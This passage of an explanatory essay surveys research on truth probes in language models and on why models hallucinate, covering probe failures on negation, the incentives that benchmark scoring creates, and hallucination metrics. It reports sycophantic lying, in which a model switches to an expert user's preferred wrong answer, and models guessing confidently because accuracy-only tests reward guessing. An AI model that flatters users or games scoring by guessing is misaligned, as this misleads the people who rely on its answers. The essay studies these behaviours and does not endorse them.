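The other experiment used invented arithmetic, in which every operator has a true and a false meaning and each equation begins with the name of the agent who wrote it. In one version, some agents were mostly truthful on every operator. The model then gave the true result for a new truthful agent on an operator it had never seen that agent use. In the other version, each of the main agents was truthful on only half of the operators, so no group was truthful across all operators. Although the model had seen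 true results for every operator, it used the false meaning for the new agent, following the agent whose record was most similar.

The two hypotheses are closely related, and Ravfogel and colleagues present theirs as a simple way to quantify the earlier one. They differ in the evidence available to the model. Joshi and colleagues leave open what the shared features are, suggesting formality of style and agreement on certain facts, and in their arithmetic experiment the model can use the agent's name as a cue. The four-token data has no names or style, so the model can only judge a source by checking its first claim against memory. The Llama test seems to favour some checking of content, since its false sentences were ordinary statements with one attribute swapped, and style could hardly have given them away. Real text offers both kinds of evidence, and a model would presumably use both, though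 neither would reveal that a sober encyclopedia article was repeating a myth.

### Whether false claims cluster in real text

Both accounts hold only if falsehoods cluster by source. Ravfogel and colleagues tried to measure this with a collection of documents in which annotators had labelled each event as certain, possible or certain not to have happened. Of the 71,274 events with "certain" labels, 2.09% were certain not to have happened, which they call certain-false. If such events were scattered independently, two events from the same document would both be certain-false 0.044% of the time, but the observed figure was 0.090%, about twice as high. Once a document contains one certain-false event, the chance that another event in it is also certain-false therefore rises from about 2% to about 4%.

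However, *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the labels, uses the negative label for an event that a text presents as certain not to have happened, not for a false claim. In one of its examples, a driver braked and reversed the engine but couldn't stop in time. The event "stop" gets the negative label, though the sentence may be true. The annotators worked from the text alone, so they would have given a positive label to a battle that an article had invented.

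The documents are also less varied than the "news articles" that Ravfogel and colleagues describe. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MAVEN*, took them from the introductions of Wikipedia articles, about a third of which concern military conflicts. An article about a failed invasion will naturally mention several things that didn't happen, such as a landing that the commanders called off and a city that never fell. One annotation rule may have added to the clustering, because it extended an event's negative label to the events in the same document that were its preconditions.

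The figures show that non-events cluster in Wikipedia introductions, but they don't show that false claims cluster by source. The hypothesis remains plausible, and Llama's response to false sentences is indirect evidence for it, though a model might also respond that way because it tends to continue patterns in its prompt. A direct test would use documents in which fact-checkers had rated each claim against outside evidence, and check whether one false claim makes another more likely when the topic is held fixed.

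## Searching large models for a direction that marks truth

Ravfogel and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B separated true from false on one subject, the language a person speaks. A model that marked truth in general would also have to do this in chemistry, arithmetic and sentences containing "not". Since 2023, researchers have looked for a truth direction, meaning a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones across such material.

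### How to build a truth probe

The usual method starts with simple sentences that people have labelled true or false. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use 1,594 sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They give the model one sentence at a time and record the activations at the last token, here the full stop, because only the activations there can depend on the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in their study, each of the 32 layers has 4,096 activations at that position.

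Call those numbers h, and let μ be their average over the training sentences. In symbols, a linear probe is then

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w until true sentences get high values and false ones get low values. The trained weights define that layer's truth direction in the 4,096-dimensional space. A simpler method uses the difference between the averages for true and false sentences, as Ravfogel and colleagues did for steering.

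The last step is to test the probe on sentences outside its training set, first on the same topic and then on others. The usual score is AUROC. A score near 0 means that the probe separates true and false sentences almost perfectly but has them the wrong way round.

### What the wording gives away

In the best-known claim for a truth direction, Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported that language models represent the truth of a statement along a linear direction, and that a probe trained on one set of statements still works on another. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that an earlier probe by Azaria and Mitchell, trained only on affirmative statements, failed on sentences with "not". According to *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), Marks and Tegmark's probes could handle both affirmative and negated sentences on new topics, provided that the training sentences included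 both kinds.

In October 2026, Garg checked how much of this the wording alone could explain. Garg trained ordinary classifiers on the words and short runs of letters in each statement, without any language model, and then tested them on the same transfers as the published probes. The scores below are accuracies, and random guessing would score 0.50.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Probe, Llama-2-13B | Probe, Llama-2-70B |
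|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Translations with "not" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities without "not" | Cities with "not" | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two rows are good evidence for Marks and Tegmark's claim. The wording of number comparisons doesn't help a probe judge statements about Spanish vocabulary, so the probe must be detecting something the model has stored or computed.

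The bottom row shows how a probe can go wrong. A classifier trained on "larger than" sentences could learn, for example, that they are true when they start with a big number. That cue is wrong every time for "smaller than" sentences, and the wording-only classifier gets none of them right. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model got 7% right, so it had probably learned much the same cue. When the training set contains both comparisons, the cue no longer matches the labels. The probe trained on both is the one that scored 0.97 on Spanish. The choice of training sentences seems to matter at least as much as model size. The 70-billion-parameter model did better on the bottom row but worse than the smaller one on cities with "not".

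A probe can also score highly within a single dataset without detecting truth. Garg's classifiers, using only the wording of the statements, scored 0.97 to 0.99 on held-out number comparisons, which leaves a probe almost no room to improve. They scored close to chance on most of the other datasets, although a better text classifier might find cues they missed.

### Why a probe reverses on "not"

Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation for the trouble with negation. They took statements on six topics, including chemical symbols, animals and inventors, and inserted "not" into each one. "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'" is false, so its negation is true. They then modelled the activation for each statement as

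a ≈ μᵢ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μᵢ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The vector t_P depends on the wording: among affirmative statements it points towards the true ones, but among negated statements it points towards the false ones.

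At layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. It also worked on German sentences and on pairs of claims joined by "and" or "or", none of which were in the training data. Models from the Gemma and Mistral families had a similar pair of directions.

The formula shows what happens to a probe trained only on affirmative sentences. In those sentences p is +1, so true and false statements differ by 2(t_G + t_P), and a probe built from averages points along t_G + t_P. In negated sentences, true and false differ by 2(t_G − t_P). The gap that the probe finds there is proportional to

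(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is the longer vector, the gap is positive and the probe works on negated sentences. If both have the same length, the gap is zero and the probe can't separate true from false. If t_P is longer, the probe swaps true and false.

Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on affirmative city sentences in Llama-3.1-8B worked on negated sentences only from the middle layers onwards. On other affirmative city sentences, it was nearly perfect from layer 4. On negated sentences, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that it ranked false sentences above true ones. The strength of the two directions changed accordingly. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 t_G was ahead and t_P was fading.

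Bürger and colleagues had looked only at layer 12, because true and false statements were furthest apart there. Poulis and colleagues therefore treat the two-dimensional picture as one stage of a transition rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth. This seems right for Llama, and it means that researchers who study only one layer can easily mistake a passing stage for the final result.

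Poulis and colleagues say that the early probes mainly capture polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. But polarity alone couldn't separate true affirmative sentences from false ones. A more specific reading is that the probes capture the product τ·p, which equals +1 exactly when the named city is in the named country, whatever the sentence claims. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both get +1. The early layers may encode that Paris and France go together, as Ravfogel and colleagues' small network did for its pairs, and the later layers may then adjust for the "not".

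### From one fact to counting and sums

Judging a sentence about a city requires only one stored fact. Poulis and colleagues also built harder tasks from the same facts, so that the extra difficulty would not come from obscure geography. They added a set of arithmetic problems in which the false sums are wrong by at most 10, so the errors are not obvious.

| Task | Example | Where truth becomes readable |
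|---|---|---|
| One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." | Early to middle layers |
| One fact with "not" | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | Early to middle layers |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle layers |
| Count of two cities | Exactly two of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | Early to middle layers |
| Count of five or six cities | Exactly two of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | Late layers, and less clearly |
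| One to three operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late layers, and less clearly with each added operation |

The model can handle a list of two cities by checking each one, without having to count. With three cities, the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on the same task fell from about 1.0 to about 0.8, and longer lists lowered it only slightly more. This suggests that counting is the obstacle, although the sentences also get longer as the tasks get harder.

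Transfer to the harder tasks was poor. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations therefore carried some information about the right answer, but along a different direction. Transfer from the harder tasks could be surprisingly good. A probe trained on one-step sums averaged 0.96 at layer 25 on the tasks with one or two city facts.

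Low scores on hard tasks are difficult to interpret because the study didn't check whether the models could answer the questions. If Llama can't work out a three-step sum before the full stop, its activations at that point don't encode whether the sum is correct, so no probe can detect it. The four models had only 2 to 9 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model, which would write out the intermediate steps.

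Instructions also change the direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each sentence and "Answer:" after it. For simple city facts, the resulting direction was almost perpendicular to the one from the bare sentence, although several other wordings of the instruction gave directions close to each other. Adding the question without "Answer:" changed little. Replacing the question with a nonsense sentence but keeping "Answer:" turned the direction, though less than a real instruction did. This may be because the model is about to produce a yes or a no after "Answer:", so the probe detects the coming reply instead of a property of the sentence. With instructions, probes trained on two-step sums scored 0.96 on simple city facts, where they had done poorly without them, but transfer to the counting tasks stayed low.

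### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

The tasks so far concern plain facts and calculations. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model that developers have post-trained for chat:

- definitional, such as that a triangle has three sides
- empirical, such as the temperature at which water boils
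- logical, such as that A implies C if A implies B and B implies C
- fictional, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor
- ethical, such as whether an action described in the prompt is wrong

A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. In the fictional case, "Peter Pan can fly" falls on the true side even though Peter Pan doesn't exist. The shared direction therefore seems to mark something like the accepted answer, which for fiction is what is true within the story.

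The same probes did little better than chance on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. For sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions from a standard multiple-choice exam, then asked them again with a short biography of an expert user who stated a preferred answer. They counted the reply as a lie if the user preferred a different answer and the model switched to it, which happened 8.5% of the time. In the matching honest case, the same expert preferred the model's original answer and the model gave it.

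The probes failed to separate honest replies from sycophantic ones even when the researchers kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so that the honest replies were right and the sycophantic ones wrong. This makes the result hard to dismiss as a problem of definition, although "lie" may be too strong a word for a sycophantic reply. A physicist's opinion is evidence about physics, and a model that defers to it might have updated its answer.

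In the expectation-inverted test, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A true statement then violates the request, so Ying and colleagues label it as the lie. With these labels, a probe that detected only literal truth would score near 0, and one that detected compliance with the request would score near 1. A score around 0.55 fits neither. A probe trained on this test scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, well below chance.

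Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the material together, and it did about as well on each part as the best specialised probe. They conclude that a general direction exists but that training on one kind of truth fails to find it. They describe a spectrum, with general and narrow directions in the same model. To support this, they repeatedly found a direction that worked on everything, removed it from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. After removing the general directions, and others shared by several kinds of truth, they could still find directions that worked on one kind and were near chance on the rest.

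The joint probe is weaker evidence for a single marker of truth than it may appear. A linear probe can add several narrow directions together, and Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be such sums. The joint probe also has to classify the same true sentence as honest under one prompt and as lying under the pretend-dishonest prompt, so its output can't depend only on whether the sentence is true.

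#### When different directions give the same answers

Researchers often compare two truth directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. By this measure they often look unrelated. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), for instance, reports nearly perpendicular directions across tasks for probes that judge the model's own answers. Ying and colleagues found that the measure can mislead, and used a corrected version:

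cos_Σ(a, b) = (a · Σb) / √((a · Σa)(b · Σb))

Here a and b are the weights of the two probes, and Σ records how the activations vary together over the test sentences. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those sentences. Suppose a network has two activations, the second of which never changes. Probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of about −0.92, so they look nearly opposite, but they rank every sentence identically. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 activations per position in each layer, but on this material they varied along fewer than 100 directions, so large differences between two probes' weights may have no effect on their scores.

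The corrected measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Some of that fit is automatic, since two probes with closely correlated scores will usually succeed and fail on the same sentences. Even so, a right angle between two directions is poor evidence of two separate notions of truth unless the probes also fail to transfer.

#### Before and after post-training

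Sycophancy is more sharply separated from other falsehoods in chat models than in base models. Probes trained on the four kinds of truth other than ethical truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The comparison shows only a correlation, and in the Qwen models the shift appeared under only one of the probe settings tested.

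### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

All these probes classify every statement as either true or false. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training text never mentioned Bissau has no information about whether it is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue for a third category. A statement counts as true for the model if what the model has learned sufficiently supports it, as false if what the model has learned sufficiently supports its negation, and as neither if neither has sufficient support.

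Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained one probe to pick out true statements, another for false ones and a third for statements that are neither, then combined the scores into three probabilities. They built examples of the third category from invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A probe that only separates true from false has no category for such a sentence and can classify it as true or false with high confidence.

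They also dropped the assumption that the signal sits at the last token. Their method takes the activations for every token in a statement and learns which ones carry the signal. It looks for it only in the part that completes the claim, so in "The city of Riga is in Latvia" it uses "Latvia" and treats the earlier words as having no truth value yet.

A study of 16 open models reported that the "neither" signal is distinct from the signals for truth and falsehood, and that falsehood is not simply the opposite of truth. It also found that common probes gave no reliable direction that carried over to other material, and that in some settings they did worse than asking the model whether the statement was true.

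The "neither" statements all use invented names, which weakens the evidence for the third signal. The probe may be detecting unfamiliar words, much as the signal for illegal moves in Othello-GPT may reflect unfamiliar positions. A better test would use well-known people and places in statements that nobody has established as true or false.

The method can also return a set of labels instead of just one. A set with both "true" and "false" signals doubt. The researchers choose a rate, such as 90%, and the set should contain the correct label at least that often. This guarantee concerns the labels that people gave the statements, so it doesn't show how strongly the model itself supports a claim. It also depends on new statements resembling the ones used to set up the method.

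### Rewording and added context

If a model represents the truth of a claim, that representation should survive trivial changes to the text. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that superficial changes in presentation made true and false statements harder to separate, whichever probing method, model family or dataset they used. The separation was no more robust on material where the model usually answers correctly. They conclude that how a model represents a statement's truth depends partly on how closely the statement resembles its training data.

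Alternatively, the probe may be brittle while the model's knowledge is sound. The joint-training result of Ying and colleagues shows that a probe can fail on new material even when a single direction would cover both that material and the training data. Training a probe on many surface forms at once could help decide between these explanations. If the probe still failed on a new form, the case for brittle knowledge would be stronger.

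Context also changes the geometry. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) instructed four models to support and then refute each statement, with and without a passage of relevant text. They subtracted the activations that preceded the false reply from those that preceded the true one, and compared the resulting vectors.

In early layers, the vectors with and without the passage were almost perpendicular. Their directions became more similar in the middle layers, then either stayed similar or diverged again. The passage usually made the vector longer, so the true and false replies were further apart. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned turned the vector more than passages that agreed with it. A probe trained on sentences without a passage may therefore be unreliable when the model is answering from a document, especially if the document contradicts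 its training.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A successful probe is evidence that truth labels can be read from a model's activations on the kinds of material tested. The evidence is stronger when the tests rule out wording, negation and topic as explanations for the probe's success. It doesn't show that the model uses the same information when it answers, or that the model's internal state counts as a belief, which has to meet further criteria.

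To test whether Llama-8B uses truth directions when answering, Ying and colleagues steered it on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong one's. Adding narrow truth directions to the activations increased this log ratio by 0.05 on average, which raises the ratio itself by about 5%. The general direction, which was best for reading truth across domains, reduced the log ratio by 0.07, making correct answers slightly less likely relative to wrong ones.

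These effects were small compared with those of the Othello edits, which brought the model's predictions almost fully into line with the altered board. Steering had the largest effect where the model already strongly favoured the right answer, and almost none where it favoured the wrong one.

Adarsh and colleagues report the stronger result that steering along their vectors reliably flipped the models' outputs. But each vector comes from a pair of prompts, one telling the model to support a statement and the other telling it to refute it. Adding the vector may simply push the model towards the other instruction, which would flip the output without changing any internal marker of truth.

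A more convincing test would start with a direction found on bare statements, with no instruction to agree or disagree. Researchers would shift the activations for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" towards the false side and ask the model whether the statement is correct. This should change the reply, while shifts of the same size in random directions should not, and the model should still write fluently about other things. The same edit should also work on topics that were not used to find the direction. Researchers would also ask the model to name the capital. If it rejected the statement but still named Canberra, it would be using the direction to judge statements and something else to recall facts.

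## Unknown birthdays and why models guess

A model has no basis for marking a statement as true or false if its training text doesn't show which it is, but users can still ask about it. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. The prompt told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

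These dates don't track the truth in Nozick's sense, since the model would presumably have given the same ones if Kalai had been born on another day. They also differ from the misconceptions in *TruthfulQA*, because there is no popular mistake about Kalai's birthday for a model to copy.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that predicting text leads a model to guess at some facts even if every sentence in its training text is true. They also argue that the usual tests then reward it for guessing. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which released an earlier version as a preprint in September 2025. Nature published the revised version in April 2026.

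### Judging statements and producing them

For a thousand people and 365 possible birthdays, there are 365,000 statements of the form "this person was born on that date". Of these, 1,000 are true and 364,000 are false. V is the set of true statements, E is the set of false ones, and |V| and |E| are their sizes.

Kalai and colleagues use the language model as a judge of such statements. Their "is it valid?" test consists half of true statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half of false ones, drawn at random from E. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. Their theorem relates the judge's mistakes to the model's own:

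err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's generated statements that are false.
- err_iiv is the share of test statements that the judge gets wrong.
- |V|/|E| is the ratio of true statements to false ones, here 1/364.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it rates above 1/|E| and the total that the training text gives to those same statements.

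Suppose the model's training text included none of these birthdays, so the model spreads its probability evenly over all 365,000 statements. Each gets slightly less than 1/|E|, so the judge rejects them all. Its only mistakes are on the true statements, all of which it gets wrong, so err_iiv is 0.5. No statement is above the 1/|E| threshold, so δ is 0. By the theorem, at least 1 − 1/364 of the model's statements will be false, or about 99.7%. The actual figure is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

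The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model gave it a probability above 1/|E|. The same statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the judge rejects true statements, the model gave each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|. But when δ is small, the model gives all its low-probability statements together about as much probability as the training text does. The true ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, so the rest goes to false statements.

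### Why calibration leads to guessing

A model could avoid every error by always answering "I don't know", which is a valid statement under the theorem. Suppose that in a tenth of the training sentences about these thousand people, the writer admits to not knowing the birthday. A model that always answers this way gives such sentences a total probability of 1, compared with 0.1 in the training text, so δ is 0.9. That cancels the rest of the bound, and the theorem allows an error rate of zero.

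If one in ten sentences about birthdays in the training text is an admission of ignorance, a model that produces only such admissions would predict the text very poorly, because it would give no probability to the other nine. A calibrated model that has learned none of the dates would produce an admission of ignorance one time in ten and a date the other nine, so about 90% of its statements would be false. Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would therefore reduce guessing only in proportion to their share of the text.

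Training tends to keep δ small. Suppose we multiply the probability of every statement above the line by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the training loss with respect to s equals the model's total probability for those statements minus the training text's total, so its size is δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, and a model flexible enough to make that change will usually learn to do so.

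δ compares the model with its training text, not with the facts, and it does so only at a single threshold. Even so, a model can be well calibrated about the facts and still nearly always wrong. If it gives each date a 1 in 365 chance of being Kalai's birthday, its probabilities are reasonable for someone who knows nothing about him. The errors come from naming a date anyway.

### People mentioned once

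The theorem doesn't determine how many facts a model will be unable to judge. For facts with no pattern behind them, Kalai and colleagues estimate this from the singleton rate, the share of training examples that answer a question no other example answers.

Suppose a sample contains 1,000 sentences that each give someone's birthday, and 200 of them are about people who appear in no other sentence. The singleton rate is then 20%. If we take each sentence in turn and look for the same person in the other 999, we find no match in exactly 200 cases. So a new sentence from the same source has roughly a 20% chance of being about someone who isn't in the sample. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated model has to guess those people's birthdays, and nearly every guess will be wrong, so it should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

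The number of people mentioned only once matters because it indicates how many people the sample missed altogether. It does not imply that models get the once-mentioned people wrong, since a model may well memorise a birthday from one obituary.

The figure of 20% also leaves out some correction terms. With N training examples, the full bound is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for birthdays. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. If δ is zero and sr is 20%, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, and a hundred million guarantee about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is no higher than about sr, so for large samples the estimate can't be improved much.

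Almost every country's capital appears many times in training text, so the singleton rate for capitals is close to zero and the bound gives no meaningful minimum error rate for them. This fits the observation that models rarely get capitals wrong. Kalai and colleagues report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

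### How far the idealised case carries over

The singleton result assumes that every fact is random and unrelated to the others, and that there is only one way to write it. Few facts are like this. A person's name is some evidence of where they were born, and a court's earlier rulings are some evidence of its next one. The general theorem doesn't need these assumptions. Where there is a pattern, the judge makes fewer mistakes, so err_iiv falls and the bound falls with it. The theorem therefore predicts little until someone shows which facts a model can't judge. It is clear that a model can't judge the birthdays of strangers, but much less clear whether it can judge drug doses.

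The result also assumes that people's questions cover the same subjects in the same proportions as the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and say one may expect even more errors when it doesn't hold. That seems right for a genealogist who asks mainly about obscure people, but someone who asks only about film stars would probably see fewer errors.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, although real text contains plenty. This assumption makes the conclusion stronger, because it means that cleaning the data would not be enough to prevent errors. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes that a model learns from its training text. It is reasonable to expect that real data would lead to more errors, but this has not been proved.

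Models can also make errors when no facts are missing. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, although the question included the word. OpenAI attributes this to the model being poorly suited to the task, since it processes tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D.

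### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is a 2024 paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, another of the four authors. According to the later papers, hallucination is not inevitable. These claims are compatible because the 2024 argument applies to calibrated models, and developers don't have to leave a model calibrated to its training text. OpenAI gives the example of a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which answers questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3 + 8" and says "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it would be useless at predicting text.

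Post-training can make a language model somewhat less calibrated. OpenAI reprints charts of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. But losing calibration doesn't by itself reduce errors, because a model can also become miscalibrated by growing more confident in its guesses.

The database example shows only that a system can avoid hallucination by answering very little. It is harder to say whether a broadly useful model can avoid it too. The preprint cites theoretical work that finds that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. OpenAI also points out that no model can reach perfect accuracy, because some questions have no available answer, whatever the model's size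 or ability to search. A model has to abstain on those questions to avoid hallucinating.

### When a guess pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average by guessing, even if that chance is 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, scores replies from 1 to 10. An "I don't know" may get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

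Some school exams deal with guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with probability c of being right can expect

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive exactly when c is greater than t, so t is the confidence above which an answer is worth giving. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 0.5/0.5 = 1, a threshold of 0.75 requires 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a threshold of 0.9 requires 0.9/0.1 = 9. (The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, which must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 makes guessing worthwhile above two-thirds. The Nature version has 3.)

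| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. Without this, a model that often abstains and one that often guesses are each suited to a different penalty, and no single model does best under all of them unless it is always right. With the penalty stated, one model can guess when there is no penalty for errors and abstain when the penalty is high. They also want developers to add these rubrics to the leading tests of coding, mathematics and science, because separate tests for hallucination rarely appear on leaderboards.

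Stating the scoring rule in the prompt changed how two OpenAI models ranked on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico. With no scoring rule, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt said that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini.

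### A check that costs accuracy

The main experiment in the Nature paper tests whether a developer who cares about test scores would adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they don't, the system replies "I don't know". The table gives the results for prompts with no information about scoring. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores, since a score with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

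| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from the fourth. It also lowered accuracy every time, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

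When the prompt stated the rubric, the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so at zero Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers when they disagreed, instead of declining. The improvement of one or two percentage points at zero therefore comes from choosing between two answers rather than from abstaining.

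The check also improved scores when the prompt didn't mention the penalty for errors. With a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 when the prompt didn't state the penalty, and from 0.18 to 0.30 when it did. Stating the penalty also helped without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so these models can adjust how often they answer.

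The models don't adjust enough to the scoring rule, even though the prompt states it. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

### What a hallucination rate counts

Some newer tests do penalise wrong answers, but their headline figures are easy to misread. In Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, the testing company Artificial Analysis describes 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law to software. Models answer without search or other tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model sorts the replies into c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted. Two of the resulting measures are

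hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (April 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. That 86% applies only to the 43% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so about 37% of all its replies were wrong. The net score of 20 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page confirms this, since it equals 57 − 37.

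*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, wrongly defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro, which under that definition would add up to 142% of the questions.

Any two of accuracy, hallucination rate and net score determine the third and the share of wrong replies. The table fills in missing figures this way, so those figures are approximate. The last two rows use Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that drops questions most models had come to answer correctly. Its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

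| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 | 55% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 46% | 20% | 36% | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most correct answers of any model on the newer version, but it also gives about five times as many wrong ones as Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon is probably the better choice for users who can't easily check the answers, while others might prefer Fable.

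The hallucination rate can also rank models misleadingly. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and 9 incorrectly, and declines one. Its rate is 90%. Another answers 10 correctly and 45 incorrectly, and declines 45, for a rate of 50%. The second looks more reliable by this measure but gives five times as many wrong answers. The rate is only a rough measure of guessing, because a model can answer wrongly even when it has learned the right fact.

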